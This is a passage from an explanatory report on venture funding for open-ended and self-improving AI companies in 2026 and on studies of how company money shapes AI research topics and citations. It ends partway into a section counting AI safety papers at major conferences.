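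His account is plausible, and he has seen these incentives in several companies, but he doesn't say how many projects were abandoned or groups closed. He also has a professional interest in open-ended research. He admits that academic scientists face the same problem, since grant agencies also ask for deliverables. He considers the pressure weaker in academia, though companies offer far more computing power. In a start-up built around an unusual idea, that idea is the whole business, so researchers don't have colleagues earning bonuses for safer work.

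Stanley's argument about targets applies to research on controllable systems as much as to open-ended research. A safety researcher who spends three years on an idea that may never improve a product faces the same yearly evaluation as someone who evolves artificial creatures. Customers' demand for obedient products protects her only if her work makes the product more obedient soon enough for a manager to notice.

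## Venture capital for open-ended and self-improving AI

A start-up built on an unusual research idea has to persuade investors, but it doesn't have to defend the idea against colleagues with sales targets. In 2026 several start-ups persuaded investors within months, and some of them want to do the kind of research that Stanley, Lehman and Soros called neglected in 2017. Their success in raising money is the strongest evidence against the claim that funders avoid open-ended AI.

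Recursive, also known as Recursive Superintelligence, is the best example. The company emerged from secrecy in May 2026 with $650 million from investors, who valued it at $4.65 billion. It works on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which then does the same. In its announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company says this will happen "via open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation." Two of its founders, Jeff Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, are leading researchers in open-endedness, and Rocktäschel co-wrote the paper containing its formal definition.

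David Silver, one of the main developers of AlphaGo, had raised even more in April for his London company, Ineffable Intelligence. According to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed led a $1.1 billion round at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Silver wants to build systems that learn by trial and error instead of from human-written text.

The most recent large round went to Discovery Loop, which is building AI agents that propose experiments, run them and learn from the results. Jeff Dean resigned as Google's chief scientist in August to found it with three colleagues. According to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*, the company announced on 2 December that it had closed the $1.2 billion round.

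| Company | Raised | Valuation | What it wants to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1B (April) | $5.1B | Agents that learn from their own experience in simulations |
| Recursive | $650M (May) | $4.65B | AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms |
| Inherent | $50M (May) | Not given | AI that helps scientists find questions worth asking |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2B (December) | Not disclosed | Automated experiments, first in machine learning |

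These four rounds total $3 billion. Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026) covers more companies and puts investment in self-improving AI at more than $3 billion in the six months to mid-October and more than $5 billion since January, though its author calls the tally incomplete. The six-month figure includes $1 billion for Discovery Loop, which together with Ineffable and Recursive accounts for $2.75 billion of it. If the total was close to $3 billion, the other companies received about a tenth of it.

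In September, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) described negotiations by Emulate, whose founders had worked on Genie, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive worlds. Such worlds could give open-ended systems an endless supply of places to learn. The $700M shouldn't count as money raised, however, because a round under negotiation can shrink or collapse.

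Lila Sciences, Stanley's current employer, wants AI to run scientific research in automated laboratories. It has invested in open-endedness by hiring a team, which Stanley began building in 2025 and which now has nine members, including Lehman. In Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), Lehman recalls that Uber and OpenAI treated their work as "an interesting side quest." Stanley calls it "mission critical" at Lila. Both men were speaking to their employer's own blog, but employing a team of nine is stronger evidence of the company's commitment than their statements.

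### Why investors can back long shots

Project B in the earlier comparison had a 5 percent chance of success, too low for either the grant panel or the researcher. An investor can buy shares in twenty such projects. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A grant agency that funded the same twenty projects would have the same 64 percent chance, but the investor owns part of the winner. Suppose she pays $10 million for a tenth of each company, or $200 million in all. Nineteen companies fail, and the twentieth grows to be worth $5 billion. If that company has not diluted her stake by issuing new shares, the stake is worth $500 million, which is 2.5 times her total investment. An agency with the same record would receive no share of that gain and would have to justify the nineteen failures at its next budget hearing.

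The investor also has a reason to like projects that divide expert opinion. She can't lose more than she paid, but her stake in a success can grow many times over. Averaging reviewers' scores gives a panel no such reason to favor these projects.

The 64 percent figure depends heavily on the companies' outcomes being independent, but these companies share several assumptions. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that self-improving AI won't work for anybody in the next decade, and that otherwise each company has an independent 10 percent chance of success. Each still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the probability of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 44 percent. An investor who wants protection against this shared risk therefore has to back some companies that would succeed even if self-improving AI failed.

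An investor who bought into Recursive at a $4.65 billion valuation and gave it a 5 percent chance of success would need that success to be worth $93 billion to break even on average, before allowing for dilution or years of waiting. Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean* describes a September report that Discovery Loop was seeking money at a $50 billion valuation. At the same odds, a success there would need to be worth $1 trillion. Investors must think the chances are much better than 5 percent, or expect an enormous payoff.

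Investors may also hope that others will soon pay more. Huxiu reports that Mirendil, another company working on self-improvement, went from a $1 billion valuation to talks at a $5 billion one within a quarter. Early shareholders can make large paper gains before anyone knows whether the research has worked.

Some investors also supply the companies they fund. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, has invested in Ineffable, Recursive and Inherent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has invested in Discovery Loop and provides its cloud services. A supplier can recover some of its investment through sales, so its investment is weaker evidence of confidence in the research than the same amount from an ordinary fund.

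The investors give two main reasons. One is that existing methods may be reaching their limits. GV, Alphabet's venture capital firm and a leader of Recursive's funding round, argues in *Recursive Superintelligence* that the industry should explore other directions alongside the usual training on huge amounts of data. Huxiu reports that investors in general worry that larger models no longer improve as steeply as they did, so funds want an early stake in whatever comes next. This concern resembles Stanley's warning that a field can get stuck on its chosen measures, though the investors also expect to profit from new approaches.

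The other reason is the founders. GV calls the best companies "human capital companies at their core." Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed told City AM that Silver's career was practically an argument for his approach, and Sonya Huang of Sequoia said that fewer than a handful of people had done work as fundamental as his. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* cites a Financial Times report that Huang and Sequoia's managing partner flew to London to meet him.

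Venture capitalists who fund open-ended and self-improving AI let founders pursue aims that nobody can specify yet. They choose founders largely for their unusually strong past records, much as a grant panel would if it didn't ask applicants to state their aims.

### Testing the companies against the definition

A self-improving system is not necessarily open-ended, though the two are easy to confuse. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, an open-ended system must keep producing things that an observer finds new but can learn to understand. A program that makes itself slightly faster every day is self-improving, but if each change is a small variation on the last, it isn't open-ended, because an observer will soon know what to expect.

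Recursive published its first results in June. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. It pursues many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. The company tested it on three benchmarks:

- In NanoChat Autoresearch, the system had to train the best small language model it could in five minutes on one graphics processor. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. A public group of several dozen people and hundreds of AI agents had reached 0.9372. Recursive's system reached 0.9109.
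- In the NanoGPT Speedrun, it had to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. It cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, or by 2.8 percent.
- In SOL-ExecBench, it had to speed up 235 small programs for graphics processors. It raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1 is the estimated limit of the hardware.

The system also slightly beat the public group on NanoChat when it started from a much weaker basic model, improving the score from 1.059 to 0.9344. Recursive concedes that this doesn't prove the system discovered its improvements independently, because the language models inside it may have already learned the group's techniques.

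These results are real, and Huxiu was wrong to write in October that the company had shown nothing verifiable. They are also optimisation results. Recursive says its system automates research "for a target objective", and the company chose benchmarks with clear scores and quick feedback. The third benchmark has a built-in ceiling. A search that keeps only higher scores has less room to improve as it approaches that ceiling, however inventive its earlier solutions were.

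AlphaGo, which Hughes and colleagues count as open-ended, had a fixed objective, as does a five-minute training contest. But AlphaGo learned by playing against versions of itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did, while the contest doesn't get harder in that way.

Recursive's case for open-endedness rests more on its plans. GV says the system learns to identify its own limitations and write its own benchmarks, so its targets would change as it improved. Four of the company's employees worked with Clune on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions, any of which it can modify to make new ones. Richard Socher, the chief executive, distinguishes systems that really improve themselves from short optimisation runs on benchmarks, according to the summary of his talk *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026).

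Self-improving AI faces two problems. The first is evaluation, since someone or something has to judge which new versions are worth keeping. An expert interviewed in Der Spiegel (2026) said that people still choose which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI isn't yet good enough at evaluating its own results. If an AI can't tell a good change from a bad one, the process may stop after a single round. The second problem is learnability, because a system could rewrite itself until no engineer could understand it.

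Ineffable's method doesn't necessarily produce open-ended systems either. As Kahn explains in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026), an agent in reinforcement learning learns to maximise a reward that its trainer sets. For example, an agent rewarded for finishing laps of one racetrack quickly may at first find surprising ways through the corners. Once it drives almost perfectly, every lap looks the same, and an observer learns nothing more from watching it.

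The result could be different if the tracks, opponents and rewards kept changing. Silver speaks of systems that can learn "forever" and might discover new kinds of science or government. Such systems would count as open-ended if people could understand their discoveries. But an agent that keeps learning may only be learning what people already know. Whether Ineffable's agents turn out to be open-ended depends on who or what keeps giving them new problems, which a reward alone doesn't determine.

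Discovery Loop has the weakest claim of the four to being open-ended. *Discovery Loop*, by the company's lead investor, Radical Ventures, describes systems that run thousands of experiments in parallel, starting with research on machine learning. The company later wants to apply them to almost all of the US National Academy of Engineering's 14 grand challenges, which include making solar energy economical. This research is driven by unusually ambitious objectives, the kind Stanley and Lehman distrust most. The company says it has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, but that number doesn't show whether anyone learned something from the last thousand that they hadn't learned from the first thousand.

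Inherent may come closest in its stated purpose. Edward Hughes, the first author of the formal definition, co-founded the company. Index Ventures, which co-led its funding round, says current models are trained to give good answers rather than to identify questions worth asking, and hopes that open-ended exploration will lead to new inventions. Inherent's planned system, Faraday, is meant to work with people, which should help them follow what it finds. Yet the company raised only $50 million, less than 2 percent of the total in the table.

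Lila's team defines open-endedness a little differently. Stanley describes it as a search that branches out and keeps producing interesting discoveries indefinitely. "Interesting" is harder to measure than prediction error, and how to judge it is one of the team's research topics. The team's main tools are quality-diversity algorithms, which look for good solutions of many kinds. Thomas Sheppard, a team member, uses restaurants as an example. An ordinary search finds the best-rated restaurant in San Francisco, while a quality-diversity search finds the best one at each price in each neighbourhood.

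That search isn't open-ended by itself. With five price levels and thirty neighbourhoods, it has 150 combinations to fill, and after that it can only replace one restaurant with a better one. To continue indefinitely, it would have to invent new categories. The team is working on ways to make it open-ended, such as using software to record the ideas a language model has already suggested and prompt the model for different ones.

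The amount of venture capital for open-endedness therefore depends on which companies count. Recursive and Inherent, which explicitly base their plans on open-ended methods, raised $700 million between them. Including Ineffable and Discovery Loop brings the total to $3 billion. Even the smaller figure is hard to reconcile with the 2017 complaint that the field had no substantive funding, at least for open-ended methods that might produce powerful AI.

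### How far the money reaches

Recursive has committed $410 million of the $700 million to a multi-year contract with Amazon Web Services, so most of the money will go to computing power rather than to the salaries of open-endedness researchers. The company expects any later deals of this kind to be larger. It has about 25 staff, according to Dina (2026) in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*, and Socher says he cares less about headcount than about "agent count".

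Most founders who attract this money have spent years at the largest laboratories. The Chinese companies in Huxiu's tally are a partial exception, since young academics founded several of them. Chen Yongchao, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University, started 超衍智能 (Chaoyan Zhineng) in June 2026 and raised nearly 400 million yuan, a little under $60 million, within about three months. But he too had an elite post, and his company raised about a twentieth as much as Discovery Loop.

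Outsiders can check little of what the companies have achieved. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) reports Dean's claim that each of his employees is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, but he published no data to support this. Huxiu concludes that no company has yet made self-improvement work as a complete cycle. The funding rounds are poor evidence that open-ended methods work, though they are good evidence of what investors will fund.

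Investors will also want products. Recursive intends to start with AI research and then move on to areas such as medicine and batteries. Bug's *Startup dobio 650 milijuna USD za AI koji se sam razvija* reports that Socher expects self-improvement never to end, but also wants a viable company whose products people use. The two aims are compatible while money is plentiful, but if it runs short, the company will have a reason to direct its system towards whatever customers will pay for.

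Lila already has to balance commercial and exploratory work. David D'Ambrosio, who left Google DeepMind for Stanley's team, says some of its projects are there to "pay the bills" while others are long-term and speculative. He thinks practical work also improves the research, because an algorithm that succeeds in a toy world may rest on assumptions that fail in a laboratory. Stanley has described how companies wear down exploratory groups, so the speculative projects are worth checking on again in a few years.

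### What a student or a small laboratory gains

A doctoral student who evolves digital creatures can't apply for any of this money unless she starts a company. She might get a job instead, but jobs are scarce. Recursive's staff, Discovery Loop's founding team of 43 and Stanley's team total about 77 people, and Dean says Discovery Loop received thousands of applications in its first 24 hours.

Researchers don't always need a long record to join Stanley's team. Sheppard was two years out of college when Lila profiled him. He had read one of Stanley's papers, run related experiments in his free time and written to its authors without an introduction. Ivy Zhang, who had graduated the year before, joined after working on artificial life at Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo. Stanley says he always wants somebody with fresh eyes on the team.

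Students can also use what the companies publish. Recursive released code and other material from its June experiments. A student with access to a suitable graphics processor can rerun the winning NanoChat solution in five minutes, but probably couldn't afford the long search that found it. Lila planned to release a set of papers in autumn 2026, along with a white paper on how to generate ideas and judge whether they are interesting.

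Some companies work directly with universities. Sakana AI and MIT collaborated on Digital Red Queen, in which language models write programs that compete for control of a simulated computer's memory in the game Core War. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the contest produced increasingly complex strategies and that separate lines of programs evolved similar solutions. Digital Red Queen is an artificial-life experiment, but Sakana also presents it as a foundation for cybersecurity work. A small group without such an application would be less likely to find a partner.

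For research of that kind, public money may matter more. The British government has given £30 million to the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, or BOLD, which brings together researchers from Imperial College London, Oxford and University College London. BOLD is an important exception among British programmes, which tend to name safety as their purpose. In *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, Ntumba justifies the lab by its expected benefits for robotics, engineering and healthcare, so even here open-endedness is a means to something else. The grant is about a tenth the size of Recursive's contract for computing power, but it pays for research at universities, where students can join without an established reputation.

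The investments might also help a student's next grant application. A reviewer who once thought research on open-endedness was unproductive may take it more seriously now that GV and Sequoia have helped lead rounds worth $1.75 billion for related work. But the reviewer may instead decide that a field with so much private money doesn't need a public grant, which would hurt researchers whose work on artificial creatures has no commercial use.

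## How company funding affects what AI researchers study and cite

Many university AI researchers rely on company money. Some hold company grants, while others use computing power, software or trained models that a company paid for, or write papers with company employees. If companies favour certain topics, these ties could draw academic research towards those topics without anyone telling researchers what to study.

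### The path from company money to academic topics

Suppose a doctoral student has two ideas. One is to make a large language model better at answering questions, and the other is to evolve small programs from scratch and see what they turn into. The first needs more graphics processors than her department owns. A company that sells language models might lend her some, or one of its researchers might join the project and bring access to them, because the work could improve its product. The company has no such reason to help with the second idea.

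The student then has to get a paper past reviewers. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), a study of research on language processing, cites interviews in which researchers agreed that a better benchmark score was the only kind of result reviewers accepted without further justification. If a company's model has the best score, the quickest way to beat it is to start from that model or a similar one. One researcher thought it unrealistic to build a competitive system alone. The evolved programs have no benchmark score, so the student would have to persuade reviewers that the programs are interesting.

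A paper on language models will also reach more people who can use and cite it, which will help when she applies for jobs. Nobody has told her what to study, and she may prefer language models, but the other idea has become harder to pursue at each step.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) describes a similar loop for the whole field. Many of the key ideas behind deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, date from the 1950s and the 1980s. They became practical at scale only in the 2010s, with large datasets and graphics processors developed for video games. Success then attracted investment, which paid for more data and better hardware. Methods that couldn't use either fell further behind, whatever their merits.

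University researchers can sometimes escape this dependence. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a review of how AI research has changed, notes that some teams have reproduced companies' advances with limited resources. Those teams still worked on problems that companies had chosen.

### Companies' share of AI research

The best-known figures come from *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023). The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author grew from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. Their share of leading results on major benchmarks, including joint work with universities, was 91 percent in the period since 2020, up from 62 percent earlier.

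Those figures describe the field before ChatGPT, and newer ones are mixed. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with a company author has been declining at five AI conferences, in data through 2024. But *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that joint papers by companies and universities have grown in number and share since 2017 or 2018.

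The most recent count, *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), covers 44,832 AI preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from 2025. It lists 18,335 as academic, 2,594 as company papers and 7,441 as joint work, so companies took part in 35 percent of the classified papers. In a hand check of 50 of the 16,462 unclassified papers, 62 percent were academic and 30 percent were joint. If that small sample is typical, companies took part in about a third of all the papers.

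*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that 27.65 percent of natural language processing papers had a company author, but only 2.68 percent had company authors alone. This frequent collaboration gives companies and universities many chances to influence each other's research.

*Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) points out that companies' share of papers is a crude measure of their influence. One company model can shape thousands of papers that no company employee helped write. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) looked at 173 notable language and vision models. Universities produced most of the leading ones around 2012, while company teams produced 25 in 2022. Company teams' papers were also more likely to be highly cited and to be disruptive, meaning that later papers tended to cite them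 instead of the work they built on. Purely academic teams' papers tended to be more novel. These findings suggest that company research does more than refine existing work, but also that unusual ideas depend heavily on universities.

### A measure of how varied AI research is

Klinger and colleagues tried to determine whether AI research as a whole was narrowing. They started with 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, the main preprint website for computer science and physics. They selected all the papers in four AI categories and those in other categories that used typical AI terms unusually often, which gave them about 100,000 AI papers.

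A program then sorted the words in the abstracts into topics by linking words that occur in the same abstracts and looking for closely connected groups. For example, it grouped "clinical", "patients" and "medical" together. The program found 750 topics, and the team removed 193 that were too common or too hard to interpret. Each paper received a mix of the remaining topics.

One of the team's three measures of diversity, the Rao-Stirling index, combines how evenly papers are spread over topics with how different the topics are:

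diversity = the sum, over every pair of topics i and j, of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is topic i's share of the research and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j. Two topics are close if they often appear in the same papers.

Suppose a field has three topics: neural networks for images, neural networks for language, and evolutionary search. The two kinds of neural network are 0.2 apart, and each is 0.8 from evolutionary search.

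| Images | Language | Evolutionary search | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.200 |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.113 |
| 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.207 |

In the second row, the calculation is 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.113. The third row has the same spread of shares, but its diversity is almost twice as high because the two large topics are very different. A field can therefore have several heavily studied topics and still score low if they are all variations on one method.

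On this index, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012, as researchers tried deep learning on many subjects, and then stagnated from 2017. A simpler measure of how evenly papers are spread over topics showed nearly the same pattern. The third measure, which ignores how common each topic is, levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with another definition of AI, another topic program, and samples of 1,000 papers from each year. The results were broadly similar, with a decline in some versions and a plateau in others. So the evidence that AI research stopped broadening is fairly good, but the evidence that it had narrowed by 2020 is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

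The index also depends on shares, which can fall while a topic grows. If a topic goes from 10 percent of 5,000 papers to 5 percent of 30,000, its share halves but the number of papers on it triples, from 500 to 1,500. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that a relative measure may understate the range of ideas in a growing field.

The index also falls when researchers combine methods that they used to keep apart, because it treats topics as close when they occur together. Digital Red Queen, for example, uses language models to write programs that compete and evolve. If hundreds of papers did something similar, the distance between language models and evolutionary search would shrink and measured diversity could drop, even though many advocates of open-ended research would welcome such work.

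### How companies' topics differ from universities'

A large collection of papers usually contains more topics than a small one, so a fair comparison needs collections of equal size. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without one, all from after 2015. The company papers were less varied in topic on every version of every measure.

The difference is less clear between individual organisations. The team compared 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, adjusting for how much each one published. Company research was less diverse in 15 of 18 versions of the comparison, but only five of those differences were statistically significant. The organisations with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft, but also the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford. These four universities are among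 those that work most with companies. Company ties may have narrowed their research, or the universities may have hired the same kind of people as the companies because both wanted experts in the fastest-advancing areas.

Companies concentrated on language, images, recommendation systems, advertising and the hardware that deep learning needs. They also wrote more than their share of the papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. That fits their preference for products that behave reliably. Universities wrote relatively more about medicine, law and ethics, so a shift towards companies' interests would probably hurt research on AI ethics as well as on unusual methods.

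Papers with a company author received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for other papers. Topic explains only part of the gap. The team estimates that company papers get about 2.5 times as many citations as other papers from the same year with similar collaboration, and about 2.1 times as many after a detailed adjustment for topic. Better-known authors and widely used software could account for some of the remaining difference.

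### Papers that acknowledge company money

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) identifies funders from papers' acknowledgements, which are more direct evidence of funding than authors' employers. The researchers used Scopus, a publication database that extracts funders' names from this text. They checked by hand the funders with more than ten papers and classed them as companies if they were neither public nor non-profit. This gave a list of 216 companies, and they used software to find close matches to it among the rarer names.

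This method identified 4,801 company-funded papers among 49,811 from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. It probably counts some company-supported research as unfunded, because researchers may not mention free computing power and a company's own staff may not acknowledge their salaries. The ten conferences exclude NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, because Gnewuch and Ruas couldn't match it in the database.

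| | Company funding | Other funding | No funding listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Mean citations | 304 | 171 | 49 |
| Average age of the work cited | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |

The clearest result is that the median company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or charitable funding. Gnewuch and Ruas give more prominence to the share of papers with a high impact, which was 12 percent for company-funded papers, 4 percent for papers with other funding and 2 percent for papers with no funding. But the threshold for high impact differed by group. It was the group's h5-index, the largest number h such that h of the group's papers have at least h citations each. Company-funded papers needed 570 citations and papers with other funding needed 893, so the gap between 12 and 4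 percent exaggerates the difference.

Funding also explains very little of the variation in how often papers are cited. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between the type of funding and citations and take this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3 percent of the variation. The right figure is the square of the correlation, which is under 2 percent.

They also describe company-funded research as insular because it cites other company-funded research 2 percentage points more than average. By the same measure, though, publicly funded papers and unfunded papers cite their own groups even more. Researchers in all three groups seem to cite work from their own circle, so the 2-point excess is weak evidence of insularity. It is still a sizeable proportional increase, since only about a tenth of the papers had company funding.

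The difference in recency is also small. On average, company-funded papers cite work that is about three months newer than what unfunded papers cite, and less than two months newer than what other funded papers cite. This gap would appear if companies put more money into fast-moving topics, so it is weak evidence that their money makes researchers forget older ideas.

Company funding may also be moving away from conferences. The share of conference papers that acknowledge company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies need conferences less now because they can publish their own technical reports and still get wide attention, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. If so, studies of conference papers will miss a growing part of companies' influence.

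### Whether the money changed anyone's topic

These studies can't show whether company money changed what people studied. Suppose a company funds 100 researchers who each write one paper, and 80 of the papers are about language models, compared with 40 out of 100 among similar researchers without company money. The counts would be the same whether 40 of the funded researchers switched topics to please the company or the company chose 80 researchers because they were already working on language models.

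The citation results have the same weakness. A company that funds researchers who are already widely cited will end up with widely cited papers even if its funding doesn't increase citations. Klinger and colleagues say that their study is descriptive, and propose following researchers who move from universities to companies to see whether their topics change.

A better test would compare what researchers studied before and after they narrowly won or narrowly missed a company grant. For this, the company would have to release its list of rejected applicants. An even better test would distribute computing power by lottery among qualified applicants, including some with unfashionable projects.

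Company funding could narrow the range of ideas in AI research without changing any researcher's mind. If companies support only people who already study language models, those people can hire more students and write more papers, so other topics make up a smaller share of research. But the claim that companies distort researchers' judgement needs evidence that individual researchers switched topics.

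### How far language models have displaced other approaches

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, about 19 percent of that year's 19,800 papers. The share of papers that rely on language models is probably higher, since a paper can use one without naming it in its title or keywords.

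The number of papers on diffusion models, which generate images and video by removing noise step by step, rose from 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew more steadily, from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025. That was slightly faster than the growth of the conferences as a whole, and some of the recent increase may come from the use of reinforcement learning to train language models.

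Some older topics stopped growing. Work on specialised translation systems, once a leading subject at the main conference on language processing, peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and has been flat since 2022. Work on several narrower tasks, such as identifying which meaning an ambiguous word has in a sentence, has levelled off or declined.

The number of papers at these conferences not labeled as language-model research almost doubled in three years, from roughly 8,400 in 2022 to 16,080 in 2025, even as language models took a much larger share of the total. An exploratory researcher may still feel crowded out, because her topic is now a smaller part of what reviewers and students see.

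Computer science research began to concentrate well before ChatGPT. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025, using 2.5 million full texts from five disciplines. Computer science papers became more alike at an almost constant rate from 2015, though the trend seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. Mathematics and physics hardly changed. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the growing similarity in computer science to researchers gathering around subjects such as deep learning and generative AI.

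This covers all of computer science, so it doesn't show that AI research itself became less varied. For example, if AI grew from 20 to 60 percent of computer science papers (invented figures), the chance that two randomly chosen papers are both about AI would rise from 4 to 36 percent, and the average pair would look more alike even if AI were as varied as before. Papers may also look more alike because they share a standard layout. The same team found that computer science papers increasingly use the same section headings, and that shared boilerplate explained much of an apparent loss of diversity in biomedical papers.

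A broader survey suggests that control has become a leading topic. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 papers from over 20 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. It describes a shift from larger models and basic perception towards "safety and controllability", AI agents and systems that combine text with images or sound. It is unclear how much of this is AI safety research, because a paper on making a product reliable could also count as "safety and controllability".

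The evidence in these studies that comes closest to open-ended research concerns evolutionary methods. Klinger and colleagues found that topics typical of arXiv's category for neural and evolutionary computing had become less prominent since the 2010s. However, that category also covers neural networks, and many deep learning papers went to the categories for images and language instead. The team also found that universities wrote relatively more than companies about swarm methods, which search for good solutions by imitating flocks or insect colonies. Most swarm methods pursue a fixed objective, so a decline in them would be weak evidence about work on artificial worlds or novelty search. The data also end before the recent investment in Recursive and similar companies.

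### When concentration is a good thing

It makes sense for researchers to do more work on methods that succeed. If language models translate well, fewer people need to build separate translation systems, and an old task may decline because someone has solved it. Shared methods also let one field borrow from another, as image researchers have done with language models. OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay summarising the Klinger study, acknowledges that concentration may simply make research more efficient by keeping people out of dead ends. Klinger and colleagues add that some of the variety in university research could come from inertia, or from a lack of the skills and equipment to use newer methods.

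The argument for continuing research on other methods is partly historical. Deep learning's main training technique was for decades a piece of mathematics with little practical use, and a field that had funded only the leading method of the 1980s might have lost it. AlphaGo combined deep learning with tree search, a much older technique. The OECD essay also argues that variety protects a field if its main method runs into a hidden limit, and that it serves users with different needs, such as schools with little data. In Kitcher's example of ten researchers, the group was more likely to succeed when three of them worked on the less promising method.

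Kitcher's calculation assumes that seven people on a method are as likely to succeed as ten. If a large language model needs hundreds of engineers and a lot of hardware, moving people to other methods could reduce its chance of success more than his example allows. Nobody has measured the benefits of variety in AI well enough to say what share the less popular methods should get. Still, spending a few percent on them would take little from the leading method, and there is some historical reason to expect an occasional large return.

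Klinger and colleagues want governments to invest patiently in second-ranked methods, but they see three obstacles. Officials are tempted to back whatever is already succeeding. Like grant panels, they know less than applicants about which ideas are good. And most public research budgets are small compared with those of large technology companies. In 2021, according to *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Google's funding of its subsidiary DeepMind alone exceeded all US non-military public funding for AI.

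*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) concludes that universities can't compete with companies at the frontier and should concentrate on judging, preserving and criticising knowledge. That advice is sensible for training the largest models, but it doesn't suit every kind of AI research. Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, for example, used simple simulated robots, and a university can still afford work on that scale.

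## How much published AI research is about safety

In 2019, three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 2,701 papers, nine of them about AI safety. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 11,979 papers, of which 999, or about one in twelve, were about safety. Researchers build careers on papers at these conferences, so safety research has become an ordinary way to earn credit in AI.

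These figures come from a count of the 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted 69,290 papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. The ten were the same three, another general AI conference, three on language processing, and three on ethics and society.

| Year | Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Safety papers at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences |
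|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 8.3% (without NeurIPS) | – |

The match is weaker confirmation than it looks because both counts used DeepSeek language models to sort papers into nearly identical classes. About 59 percent of the papers Silva and Oduro counted also come from the three conferences covered by the other count.

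Safety's share of papers at the three conferences rose 25-fold, but that multiple is uncertain because it starts from only nine papers in 2019. If the model missed another nine that year, the true rise would be about 12-fold. The estimate of growth since 2023 is much more reliable because it is based on hundreds of papers a year.

### How a language model sorts the papers

Silva and Oduro's procedure had two steps:

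1. A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability, or general machine learning. If it was unsure, it chose safety or ethics. This gave 3,172 candidates for safety.
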